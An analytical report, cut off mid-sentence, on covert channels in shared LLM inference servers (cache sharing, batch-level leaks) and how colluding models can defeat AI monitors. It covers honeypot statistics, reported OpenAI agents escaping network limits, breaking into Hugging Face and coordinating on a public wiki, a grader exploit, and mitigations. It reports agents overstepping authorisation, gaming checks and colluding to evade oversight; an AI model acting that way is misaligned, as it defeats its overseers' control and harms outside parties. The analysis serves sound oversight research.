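Some commercial services shared their caches between customers. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by comparing response times for prompts that the server should have stored with those for new ones. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if the odds of one that large arising by chance were less than one in 100 million. They found seven providers that shared stored work between customers and detected reuse at only one other, Anthropic.

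OpenAI was among the seven because of a model that turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini reused work only within a customer's own organisation. From the timing, the researchers also inferred that each token in the search model depends only on earlier ones, a design feature OpenAI had not published. Otherwise, the model could not reuse work between texts that share only their opening.

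Gu and colleagues notified the providers, and at least five made changes. A year later, Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts when he used OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly. He did find sharing at all three when he went through OpenRouter, a company that passes on requests to many providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one. Sharing appeared in every test between two customers with Groq, and in 4.8% of tests with OpenAI. It stopped when customers supplied their own account details.

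The providers drew the boundary between paying customers, which is the right place to prevent one company from spying on another. It does little for an operator who wants to keep two agents apart, because both usually belong to the same customer, and reuse among one customer's requests is normal and intended.

### Leaks inside a batch

With ordinary rounding, a request can be affected by how many other requests share its batch, but not by their contents. Some techniques for speeding up models, such as the mixture-of-experts design, allow the contents to matter too. In this design, each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that if each part can handle only a limited number of tokens, which parts process one request's tokens can depend on the other requests in the batch.

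Another is dynamic quantization, which compresses the numbers inside the model while it is running. A typical version converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 255. To do this it needs a step size, which it computes from the largest and smallest numbers present:

$$\text{step} = \frac{\max - \min}{255}$$

If the software takes the maximum and minimum over the whole batch, a neighbouring request's data, and not just its presence, can change a request's arithmetic. Suppose one request's numbers all lie between −1 and 1. On its own, its step is about 0.008, and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.502 after compression. If a neighbour's numbers go up to 9, the step for both requests grows to about 0.039, and the same 0.5 becomes 0.510.

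Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, call this contamination "Quantamination". They found that at least four popular programs compress numbers this way, either by default or as an option. vLLM, for example, does this in one of its 8-bit modes. Computing a separate step size for each token avoids the problem, and the programs that serve language models already do that in most of their other modes.

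In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, an attacker recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the tokens in another user's text. The conditions were very favourable to the attacker, since the three models had only one million to 135 million weights, tiny by current standards, and each batch held just the attacker's request and the victim's. The accuracy figures also exclude attempts that took more than four hours. This exclusion hardly matters where nearly all attempts finished, but for one model processing news articles, only eight out of 100 did. When the researchers sent one prompt to a commercial service 20 times at a temperature of zero, the probabilities still varied from run to run, and they acknowledge that such variation could mask the signal.

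Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, tested 1,680 files from a public library of models for this flaw in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. Their tool labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation in a model. If an output has more than one label, one user's data has influenced another's result. The tool found leaks in 269 files, proved that 361 had none, and was inconclusive for the other 1,050. All the leaks came from one operation that computes its step size over the whole batch. They appear to be unintentional, and the researchers describe them as potentially difficult to exploit.

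The 361 files with a clean result could still be subject to the kind of interference that Deshpande and Africa used. The tool checks whether the model's definition lets one user's data reach another user's output when the batch size is fixed. It does not check the order in which a GPU adds up the numbers, so a model that passes can still give slightly different scores when another request joins the batch.

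## What the experiments measured

Deshpande and Africa tested whether one model could pick up a signal from another through the server, and whether models that could do this were able to defeat a monitor. EconoTimes gives four results:

| What the researchers counted | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which one model identified the colour that another had selected | 1,221 | 1,221 |
| Honeypots (planted attacks) that the monitor flagged | Not given | 85% to 92% |
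| Harmless actions that the monitor flagged | 1,596 | 0 |
| Coordinated attacks that the monitor flagged | 354 | 0 |

### The colour test

A model guessing at random would have been right 12.5% of the time, or in about 153 of the 1,221 rounds, and would rarely have got more than 190. The probability of guessing every one correctly is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{1221} = 2^{-3663} \approx 2 \times 10^{-1103}$$

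This rules out luck, but not a mistake in the set-up, such as a harness that accidentally included the colour in the second model's request. The usual check is to close the suspected channel, change nothing else, and see whether the score falls to 12.5%, much as Thinking Machines Lab did with its batch-invariant kernels. The vLLM fixes that Downing mentions would allow the same comparison here, but EconoTimes reports no such result.

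Each round carried three bits, so the 1,221 rounds carried 3,663 bits, or about 458 characters of plain text. EconoTimes doesn't give the time per round, so the published figures aren't enough to calculate the channel's speed. It also doesn't say whether the signal in this test went through the batch or the cache, or whether the server was also handling other users' requests. Those requests would disturb both the batch and the cache, which affects how far the result applies in practice.

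### The monitor's scores

A monitor that catches 85% of attacks is quite useful. If it catches each attack independently with that probability, an agent that tries three attacks has only about a 1 in 300 chance of getting them all through.

The monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,596 harmless actions, so it was distinguishing attacks from harmless actions. A monitor that flagged nine in ten actions at random would also catch about 90% of honeypots, but it would raise more than 1,400 false alarms.

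EconoTimes doesn't explain why the honeypot score is a range, from 85% to 92%. The researchers may have tried several models, servers or kinds of honeypot. The difference could easily be chance if they used 100 honeypots in each case, but with 1,000 in each it would almost certainly be real.

In the coordinated attacks, the monitor cooperated with the attacking model through the shared server and did not flag what that model did. At its honeypot rate, it would have caught between 301 and 326 of the 354 attacks and missed between 28 and 53. Even at the lower rate, the probability of catching none is

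$$0.15^{354} \approx 2 \times 10^{-292}$$

so luck is not a serious explanation here either. But the calculation assumes that the attacks were as easy to recognise as the honeypots, and planted attacks can be cruder than the attacks they stand for.

The best way to check would be to show the same monitor the same 354 attacks with the channel closed. If it flagged 310 of them, the signal would account for nearly all the difference. If it flagged only 40, most of the attacks would have got through without any collusion, and the headline figure would be much less interesting. EconoTimes doesn't give a figure for this comparison, which is the most important number missing from the public account.

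### What zero exceptions can show

Three of the four results are perfect scores, but a perfect score in a limited number of trials doesn't prove that the underlying error rate is zero. Suppose an event happens with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of not seeing it in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

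$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were any higher than this, a run with no exceptions would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The bounds for the November results are:

| Event that never happened | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The second model gets the colour wrong | 1,221 | 0.25% |
| The monitor flags a harmless action | 1,596 | 0.19% |
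| The monitor flags a coordinated attack | 354 | 0.85% |

If the bound on colour errors is taken at face value, the channel is almost perfect. At an error rate of 0.25%, each round would still carry about 2.97 of the possible 3 bits. The honeypot figure of 85% is about 100 times the 0.85% bound on coordinated attacks.

Even if the false-alarm rate is no higher than the upper bound of 0.19%, most of the monitor's alarms could be false. Suppose an operator's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are attacks. At a rate of 0.19%, the monitor would raise about 190 false alarms and catch eight or nine of the attacks, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,596 harmless actions are too few to establish that.

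### Why the trials may not be independent

The bounds assume that the trials are independent, like coin tosses. They may not be, because Cankaya found that a computer's rounding errors repeat exactly under the same conditions. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same for nearly all of the dozens of set-ups that its author tried.

If a round of the colour test works once on such a machine, an exact repeat will also work. The repeat shows that the machine is consistent, but not whether a different round would fail. In the extreme case, the 1,221 rounds might consist of eight distinct situations, one for each colour, repeated about 153 times each. The effective number of trials would then be eight, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 0.25% to 31%.

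The real test was probably somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correction for trials that come in groups. If each group contains $m$ trials, and the correlation between the results within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0$ nothing is lost, and at $\rho = 1$ each group counts as a single trial. Take the 354 attacks and suppose that they were variations on 30 basic scenarios. If the variations made no difference to the monitor, the upper bound on its catch rate would be 9.5% instead of 0.85%. That is still far below 85%, so the contrast with the honeypots survives a fairly severe correction. The bound on colour errors is more fragile.

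Trials would be more independent if the model picked tokens at random, because it would write different text each time, and different text leads to different arithmetic. Other users' requests would also vary the conditions. EconoTimes doesn't report how many distinct prompts, attacks and server states the researchers used, so its readers can't tell how much to correct for dependence between trials.

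Repeating a test on one machine also gives little evidence about other machines. According to *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, different GPUs round differently enough to mask the subtle effect of changing the order of addition when someone tries to reproduce a result on other hardware. So a channel that works without error on one installation might need adjusting on another, or might not work there at all.

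### Four servers, but no separate results

The researchers tried their methods on vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy and TensorRT-LLM. LMDeploy is another open-source inference server, and TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's own. EconoTimes writes that they "evaluated the techniques" in all four but gives no results for individual servers, so the techniques may have worked less well in some, or not at all.

Neither 1,221 nor 354 is divisible by four, so neither total can come from equal numbers of trials on the four servers. EconoTimes attributes the 354 attacks to models sharing a vLLM server. The simplest explanation is that the main results come from vLLM and the researchers ran smaller tests on the other servers, but this is a guess.

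Little is public about the hardware. The researchers must have used NVIDIA GPUs, because TensorRT-LLM runs on nothing else, but EconoTimes gives neither the type nor the number. Downing's article has a picture of an NVIDIA server with L40S GPUs, but news sites often use stock pictures, so it isn't evidence of what the researchers used. EconoTimes doesn't name the models either, so there is no way to tell whether the results depend on a particular model's size or abilities.

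The sample size is at most four for the question of whether inference servers in general allow such signals, however many rounds the researchers ran on each server. Even if the methods worked on all four, the same formula would give a 95% upper bound of 53% on the share of servers where they fail. The four are also popular servers rather than a random sample. Batching and cache reuse are common techniques, which is a better reason to expect the problem elsewhere.

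### Missing an attack and keeping quiet about it

For a monitor to flag an attack, it has to recognise the attack and then report it. Leaving aside alarms raised by accident, the catch rate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{flag}) = P(\text{recognise}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{recognise})$$

On honeypots the product was at least 0.85, so each factor was also at least 0.85. On the coordinated attacks the product was at most about 0.0085, using the upper bound for independent trials. The published counts don't show which factor fell.

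EconoTimes' word "missed" fits a drop in how often the monitor recognised attacks, while Downing's phrase "colluding watchdog" fits a drop in how often it reported the attacks it recognised. If the monitor recognised the attacks as often as it recognised the honeypots, it reported at most about 1% of the attacks it recognised.

A third possibility is that the monitor never judged the actions. If a colluding monitor has information about which verdict would serve its partner, it can return that verdict without assessing whether the action is harmful. In that case, its catch rate would not measure its ability to recognise these attacks.

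Showing the monitor the same attacks without the signal would help here too. If it flagged most of them, it could evidently recognise them. Reading any reasoning the monitor wrote before its verdict might also help, although a colluding model has an incentive to mislead.

EconoTimes ends by distinguishing how well a monitor performs on known test cases from how well it spots coordination, and says the 354 attacks exposed a gap in its ability to spot coordination. This is an odd description, because the monitor was itself taking part in the coordination. If anyone failed to spot it, it was the people relying on the monitor.

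### Why a good test score may not certify a monitor

Operators plant honeypots because they can't count the real attacks that a monitor misses. They assume that a monitor that catches 90% of the planted attacks will catch about 90% of the real ones, but the November result casts doubt on this.

The first premise is that a test score predicts real performance only if the monitor treats tests and real attacks alike. This is almost obvious, but people can easily forget to check it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the tests. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars emitted far more on the road.

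Research on detecting collusion has run into the same difficulty, though no one was trying to cheat. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines probes, which look for signs of collusion in a model's internal calculations rather than in its text. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. The paper added agents that were given the same instruction but refused it, and found that the probes mostly detected whether an agent had been told to collude, rather than whether it had decided to.

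One alarm caught 93% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it mostly detected which agents had received the instruction, a clue that might be absent from real collusion. When the researchers gave all the agents the same prompt and let each choose whether to join in, the probe for that decision caught only 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

The second premise is that a hidden signal can make the monitor treat the two differently. Let $x$ stand for everything about an action that the operator can see, and let $s$ be 1 if a hidden signal accompanies the action and 0 if not. An ordinary monitor's verdict depends on $x$ alone, so a honeypot that looks like a real attack is a fair test. A colluding monitor's verdict depends on both. Since the operator's honeypots come without the signal, they measure

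$$P(\text{flag} \mid x,\ s=0)$$

whereas the operator needs to know

$$P(\text{flag} \mid x,\ s=1)$$

The two probabilities can be as different as 90% and zero. Making the honeypots more realistic doesn't help, because it only improves the match in $x$. Using more honeypots doesn't help either, because even ten thousand would give a very precise estimate of the first probability but no information about the second.

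A good honeypot score therefore isn't enough to certify a monitor that may be colluding. Any channel that the operator can't see would have the same effect, whether or not it uses GPUs, but the conclusion would not apply to a monitor with no such channel.

The experiment supports the second premise, but how strongly depends on whether the researchers mixed honeypots and coordinated attacks in the same runs. If they did, one colluding monitor caught most of the honeypots and none of the attacks, which would be direct evidence that a monitor can collude and still pass its test. If they measured the honeypot score in separate runs without collusion, the score describes an honest monitor, and it is only a plausible inference that a colluding one would score just as well. EconoTimes introduces the 354 attacks with "But when the models coordinated", which is compatible with both designs.

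### The objection that the monitor was arranged to collude

These results arguably concern only a single monitor in an experiment built to show collusion. EconoTimes doesn't report the models' instructions, but the researchers presumably arranged the cooperation. It would not be surprising for a monitor to ignore attacks if someone had told it to.

The objection is right that the figure of 354 out of 354 is not an estimate of how often monitors fail. It does not show that monitors in use today let through all attacks, or even 1% of them. Running 3,540 attacks instead would not have made the result more informative about ordinary monitors.

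The experiment doesn't need to be typical to refute the rule that a monitor with a high honeypot score will catch most real attacks, because one counterexample is enough. The two models' ability to coordinate from separate sandboxes is a less obvious result than the monitor letting attacks through.

How much the counterexample should worry an operator depends on how likely collusion was in the first place. Let $c$ be the operator's probability, before any testing, that the monitor is colluding with the agent it watches, and let $g$ be the probability of a good honeypot score. If honest and colluding monitors are equally likely to get a good score, then by Bayes' rule

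$$P(\text{colluding} \mid \text{good score}) = \frac{c\,g}{c\,g + (1-c)\,g} = c$$

The test does not change the probability $c$ that the monitor colludes. If an honest monitor catches 90% of attacks and a colluding one catches none, the expected catch rate is $0.9(1-c)$. This is 89.1% when $c$ is 1%, close to the honeypot score, and 45% when $c$ is 50%.

An operator with good reason to think $c$ is tiny can therefore keep using honeypots much as before. They are still a good test of whether an honest monitor is competent, and a monitor that does badly on them is not worth using, honest or not. But the operator needs a reason other than honeypot results to think $c$ is low, such as evidence about how the models behave or a server that gives them no way to signal.

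The expected catch rate also doesn't show how the failures would be distributed. At $c = 1\%$, most operators lose no protection, rather than 1% of it, and a few have a monitor that lets every coordinated attack through while its test scores look normal. If many operators use the same model as a monitor, their monitors may all fail at the same time.

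## Whether models would do this without being set up to

The chance that a monitor colludes with the agent it watches depends on how models behave when nobody has arranged for them to cooperate. To exchange hidden signals without outside help, two models would have to be able to discover a channel, agree on what each signal means, and send and read the signals accurately. They would also have to be inclined to do this unasked, against their instructions or their operators' restrictions, and models with the ability may not have that inclination.

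The probability that two models signal to each other unaided is a product:

$$P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{discover} \mid \text{try}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{discover}) \times P(\text{transmit} \mid \text{agree})$$

An experimenter sets every factor except transmission to 1 by giving two models a channel and a code and asking them to use both. Even if transmission works perfectly in that experiment, the product could be tiny without the setup. If each of the other three factors were 10%, it would be one in 1,000.

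### What the November experiments establish

The colour test is good evidence that the models transmitted information, but the public accounts don't establish whether they would do so without being set up to. EconoTimes doesn't report who found the channel, who decided which signal stood for which colour, or whether anyone told the models to cooperate.

The article's wording gives only weak hints about whether the models were set up to do this. It says Deshpande and Africa "evaluated the techniques" on four servers, which suggests that people had worked out the methods beforehand. But its opening sentence describes the models as coordinating through hidden signals, which would also fit models that worked out the method themselves. Downing's headline says the models "secretly talk", but an exchange can be secret from a monitoring system even if the researchers planned all of it.

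### OpenAI's October exercise

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI published the results of a large exercise in which its agents attacked copies of its research environment. According to *Agent是关不住的* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the agents' goals were to reach an outside server that OpenAI controlled, get past internal security boundaries, and exchange information with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

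In the best-known test, two agents ran in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer, with no network connection and no shared writable files. Researchers told them to exchange made-up secrets, and they did it through the processor's cache. *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU* (Antipov, 2026) reports that agents also communicated through shared storage, competition for processor time, and a cache of security certificates. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use.

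OpenAI gave the agents a lot of help, including source code, configuration details and information about possible weaknesses. In most of the communication tests, the researchers also named the channel or supplied the code, according to a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网*. In one test, the researchers supplied only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents used it to build a channel, agreed on an encoding and exchanged information.

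That test is the best public evidence that agents can do more than operate a hidden channel they are given. But it is a single test, and a list of weaknesses removes much of the work of discovery. None of these reports explains how two agents without a connection agreed on an encoding. 虎嗅网 writes that OpenAI organised the agents into teams whose members could build on each other's findings, so they may have agreed on the encoding over a permitted connection first.

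It is also unclear how far the result applies to an inference server. An agent that can run programs can examine the computer its sandbox runs on, but it usually can't examine the inference server in the same way, because the server runs elsewhere. Discovering a channel there could therefore be much harder.

The exercise didn't test whether models would communicate covertly unprompted, because the researchers had asked them to. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents found ways around the isolation "when asked".

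An incident on September 20 is more relevant to whether models would do this unprompted, although there was no second agent for the model to collude with. An internal OpenAI model got stuck on an ordinary search task. Nobody had asked it to test the network restrictions, but it found a gap in them and contacted a chatbot outside the company. It asked for the capital of France, and the chatbot answered "Paris". OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable tool-using models for 11 days.

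### The message board before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used an internal store of software packages as a message board.

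On May 12, an agent in a training run left the first entry, a note asking other agents for a missing file. Its written reasoning shows it thought a reply was unlikely. By early July, heavy use by agents had crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board as a side effect, but agents had a new board by July 8.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigated, and that 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

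No researcher had asked the agents to do any of this, so it is evidence that they were inclined to do it as well as able to. OpenAI says the agents circumvented controls, which isn't quite the same as disobeying an explicit order not to communicate. But some of them recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and carried on.

The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. It didn't report a corresponding figure for unauthorised communication.

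OpenAI believes the communication grew out of training in which it let agents delegate work and talk to each other. The agents apparently kept doing this on tasks where they were supposed to work alone, and severe cases became more frequent during one training run. If OpenAI is right, nobody set the agents up to collude, but their training had taught them that talking to other agents was useful.

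Using the board took much less ingenuity than communicating through rounding errors. The messages were mostly in recognisable English, so the agents did not need to invent a code, and one agent's note was enough to show the next that the board existed.

### The German wiki

OpenAI agents had also been using DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and colleagues found the agents' posts there in late August and published their report on September 4.

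According to passages from that report quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472*, the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet "but not to write on it". They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it was unrelated to Hugging Face.

Published counts of the agents' activity differ. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports both about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 identified agent edits on DseWiki, with 98.5% of the edits coming from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. The technology site tbreak also gives a total of 18,000 and says the agents first tried to edit a cluster of German-language wikis, on May 11. Most likely, the 17,000 figure counts only edits on DseWiki and the 18,000 figure includes posts on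 neighbouring wikis, but this is an inference, since ICTbusiness places all 18,000 on DseWiki. Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 edits is compatible with either count.

DseWiki may not have been an isolated case. Within days, volunteers were finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

As with the message board, the agents found a place to write and used it without being asked, this time despite a clear restriction. Their posts were again open to anyone who came across the site.

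### An experiment with copies of one model

Nobody can rerun those incidents under controlled conditions, so Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a small game to test for the same behaviour. Several copies of one model take a four-question quiz. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. For each question, half of the copies have the answer in their private notes.

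The copies share a simple wiki. In each round, a copy may add text to one page and then read one page before answering. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's note only by typing exactly the same title. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and do not mention that the other players are copies of the same model.

The researchers counted every occasion on which a copy lacked an answer. The collusion rate is the share of those occasions on which it answered correctly after reading the answer on a page where another copy had written it. They ran five models in groups of 2 to 128 copies:

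| Copies | Average of five models | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 21% | 34% |
| 16 | 39% | 62% | 73% |
| 128 | 56% | 87% | 93% |

Most of the increase up to 16 copies is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each copy with the answer has a probability $\pi$ of posting it under the title that a particular reader tries. If $h$ copies have the answer, the probability that the reader finds it is

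$$1 - (1-\pi)^h$$

With $\pi = 10\%$, this is 10% in a group of two, where one copy has the answer, and 57% in a group of 16, where eight do. Real groups improve more slowly because some readers try titles that hardly any other copy uses. Tan and colleagues predicted the collusion rates of groups of up to 16 copies using only measurements from pairs, with a median error of at most two percentage points.

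With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. In two of those four, the researchers traced the difference to precedent, the influence of what other copies had visibly done. Gemma copies posted answers more often after reading a page with many notes on it. To check that the page was the cause, the researchers showed one such page from a 64-copy game to copies playing in pairs, and the share that posted their answers rose from 20% to 63%.

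Precedent affected the Qwen3-8B copies that were looking for answers. Some stopped using the wiki and guessed instead after reading a page that contained only their own note. This happened 23% of the time in pairs but only 1% of the time in groups of 128, where a page rarely had just one contributor.

The experiment also separates models' ability to collude from their inclination to do so. The researchers ran 16 copies of each of 14 models, both with and without the rule against sharing. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule. Without it, they settled on one page title and passed answers 55% of the time. They were able to coordinate, but the rule had stopped them. Gemma colluded 73% of the time despite the rule, and slightly less without it. More capable models did not collude more.

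The game tests whether models break an explicit rule without being asked to, though the stakes were low, and whether they can agree on a meeting place. It doesn't test whether they can discover a channel, because the instructions described the wiki to every copy. However, Tan and colleagues cite work by Rippin and others in which models agreed less well when they had to settle on one exact scheme for hiding messages. D. D. Africa, a co-author of that work, may be the David Africa of the November experiments.

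Agreement also depends on how similar the models are. Two Gemma copies would pick the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma and a Qwen3-8B would agree only 5.4% of the time. If hidden codes follow the same pattern, a monitor is much more likely to share an unspoken code with an agent that has the same weights.

### The cases on one scale

| Case | Discovered the channel | Agreed on a code unaided | Used it against the rules, unasked |
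|---|---|---|---|
| November experiments on a shared server | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Most of OpenAI's October communication tests | Researchers named the channel or supplied the code | Researchers named the channel or supplied the code | No, researchers asked |
| The October test with a broad list | Partly | Apparently | No, researchers asked |
| Message board, May to July | Yes | Barely needed | Yes |
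| German wiki, May and June | Yes | Barely needed | Yes |
| Game with copies of one model | No, instructions described the wiki | Page titles only | Yes, in many models |

Transmission succeeded at least some of the time in every case in the table, but in no case are models known to have used a hidden channel unasked. The agents that colluded on their own initiative wrote readable messages in a place that others could visit. In the cases with a hidden channel, either researchers had told the models to use it or it is unclear from the published accounts whether they had.

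### Does ability matter without inclination?

Reddit users disagreed about what tests like the October exercise are worth. One user, quoted by 凤凰网, asked whether the agents had done this spontaneously or because researchers had given them a goal that led to it. Another replied that it is important to know the upper limit of what agents can do.

The sceptical user has a good point about frequency, because a test in which researchers supply the goal can't show how often models would adopt it themselves. The incidents also suggest that agents use the easiest route available, and an agent that can leave a note on a wiki has little reason to look for a way to communicate through GPU rounding errors.

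A hidden channel is also harder to start than a message board. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a usable board, there would be a 70% chance that at least one found it, and that agent could then leave a note to attract the others. An agent that discovers a hidden channel can't attract others this way, because the receiving model must already be looking for a signal and must interpret it as the sender does.

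Let $p$ be the probability that a given copy tries to signal through the server, and let $q_t$ be the share of such attempts that use code $t$. If an agent and its monitor are copies of one model but act independently, the probability that both try and use the same code is

$$p^2 \sum_t q_t^2$$

Suppose $p$ is 1% and two copies match on a code 30% of the time, as Qwen3-8B did on page titles. The chance that a pair colludes is then three in 100,000 if the copies try independently, but about three in 1,000 if the same circumstances always prompt both to try, which is plausible for models with identical weights. The chance therefore depends heavily on whether copies try at the same time. Nobody has measured $p$ or the match rate for a hidden channel.

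One reason to assume that models will use this ability is that people could direct them to. An attacker who wants two models to collude can find the channel and design the code in advance, so the models need only follow instructions. Tom's Hardware notes that a hijacked agent could use the processor-cache method to leak data. Getting a monitor to collude is harder because the attacker has to influence both models. But if an attacker can do that, the channel could be used even if models rarely collude spontaneously.

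Inclination is also less stable than ability. OpenAI saw unauthorised communication increase during training, and Tan and colleagues raised the rate of posting by showing copies a single page. Even identical models in the same situation behave differently. Google DeepMind gave a set of mathematics problems to 100 agents running the same model and told them not to cheat. According to Clark's account, one agent found a flaw in the automatic marking and other agents learned of it. 14% of the agents exploited the flaw, 24% refused and objected, and 62% never noticed it. A measurement of inclination that is accurate in one setting could therefore be badly wrong in another.

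It seems right for a server designer to make the cautious assumption that models will use the channel. The designer can't know which models, instructions and attackers the server will face, but the channel is a property of the server that the designer can change. The assumption is a poor guide to what models now in use are doing.

### What would settle the question

The easiest new evidence to obtain would be the instructions that Deshpande and Africa gave their models. If the instructions supplied the channel and the code, the experiments tested how well the models could transmit messages and whether the monitor would obey. If the instructions only gave the models a reason to communicate, the result would be much more surprising.

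Researchers could also repeat the experiments with less help each time, first supplying everything, then withholding the code, then the name of the channel, and finally any suggestion that the models should communicate. The step at which the models first fail would show which ability they lack. To test whether models are inclined to communicate, researchers would need to give them something to gain from it and a clear rule against it, as Tan and colleagues did.

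Researchers could adapt the quiz for this. Without the wiki, copies on one shared server would have no legitimate way to learn each other's answers. If the answers were long random numbers, a copy would almost never guess one correctly, so a copy that repeatedly gave correct answers it had never received would reveal a leak, even if the researchers didn't know how it worked. They could then test a suspected channel by closing it and checking whether the leak stopped.

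Asking a model whether it would collude is much weaker evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked an unrelated software project during a security test. 凤凰网 reports that in simulations that continued the task, the model almost always attacked, even when it had clear information that the target was a real person outside the test. In separate runs, the more clearly the researchers described the behaviour, the more likely the model was to acknowledge that it was harmful and out of bounds.

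A model's written reasoning may be more useful, because a plan to signal could appear there even if the signal itself doesn't. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors for the investigation, and agents that write openly about their plans are easier to catch than agents that don't.

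If copies had 3,000 independent opportunities to collude through the server and never did, the 95% upper bound on the rate of collusion would be about 0.1%. That would be reassuring about those models under those instructions, but it would not apply to a newer model, a larger group or a case where an attacker supplied the code.

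## The fixes and what they cost

vLLM's documentation describes two settings that match the fixes Downing mentions, one for each channel and both off by default. Batch invariance stops the size of a batch from affecting a request's results, and cache salts stop one group of requests from reusing work that the server stored for another. EconoTimes reports no run of the experiment with either setting on, so the case for them rests on how they work and on what other researchers have measured.

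### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel groups its sums the same way whatever the batch size, unlike ordinary kernels, whose grouping changes with it. Any fixed grouping works, so batch invariance makes results consistent but not more accurate.

Programmers have to settle in advance several things that a kernel would normally adapt to the batch. In a matrix multiplication, the tile size and the way the kernel splits long sums may depend on the dimensions of the weights, which never change, but not on the number of requests. In attention, the kernel cuts the earlier text into pieces of a fixed length, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the batch. If that length is 512 tokens, for example, a text of 2,100 tokens always becomes four full pieces and one of 52. If several GPUs run one model, they also have to add up their partial results in a fixed order.

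Batch-invariant kernels waste some of the hardware. When a batch is small, an ordinary kernel splits its sums across processing units so that none sits idle. A batch-invariant kernel can do this only if it also splits the sums when the batch is large and all the units would be busy anyway.

An operator turns on vLLM's batch invariance when starting the server, and it then applies to every request. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware, while an earlier version of that document listed only NVIDIA's newer H and B series. The developers have validated it on many models, including some from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and write that others may work too.

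The documentation doesn't explain why the setting is off by default, but the likely reasons are that the feature is unfinished, may slow the server down, and doesn't cover every model. It presents batch invariance as useful for finding bugs in the server or the model, for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers), and for consistency in larger systems, but not as a security measure.

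### How much slower it is

In timings that Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, a job that took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds with an unoptimised batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as on ordinary vLLM.

Later that month, LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported smaller slowdowns for its own similar mode in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Most were between 25% and 45%, with an average of 34.35%. LMSYS attributed most of the slowdown to kernels that were not yet optimised. It had turned off cache reuse for these tests, so the figures may not apply to agents, which depend heavily on reuse.

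The most recent measurements come from Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, which presents an inference server of that name. They simulated four agent-like sessions on one H200 GPU. Each session began with about 16,000 tokens of text and ran for six turns. With batch invariance on, vLLM took between 1.14 and 2.20 times as long as Vosti to complete a session, depending on the model and kernels. Vosti was itself slower than vLLM's default mode. If $r$ is the ratio between vLLM's batch-invariant mode and Vosti, then

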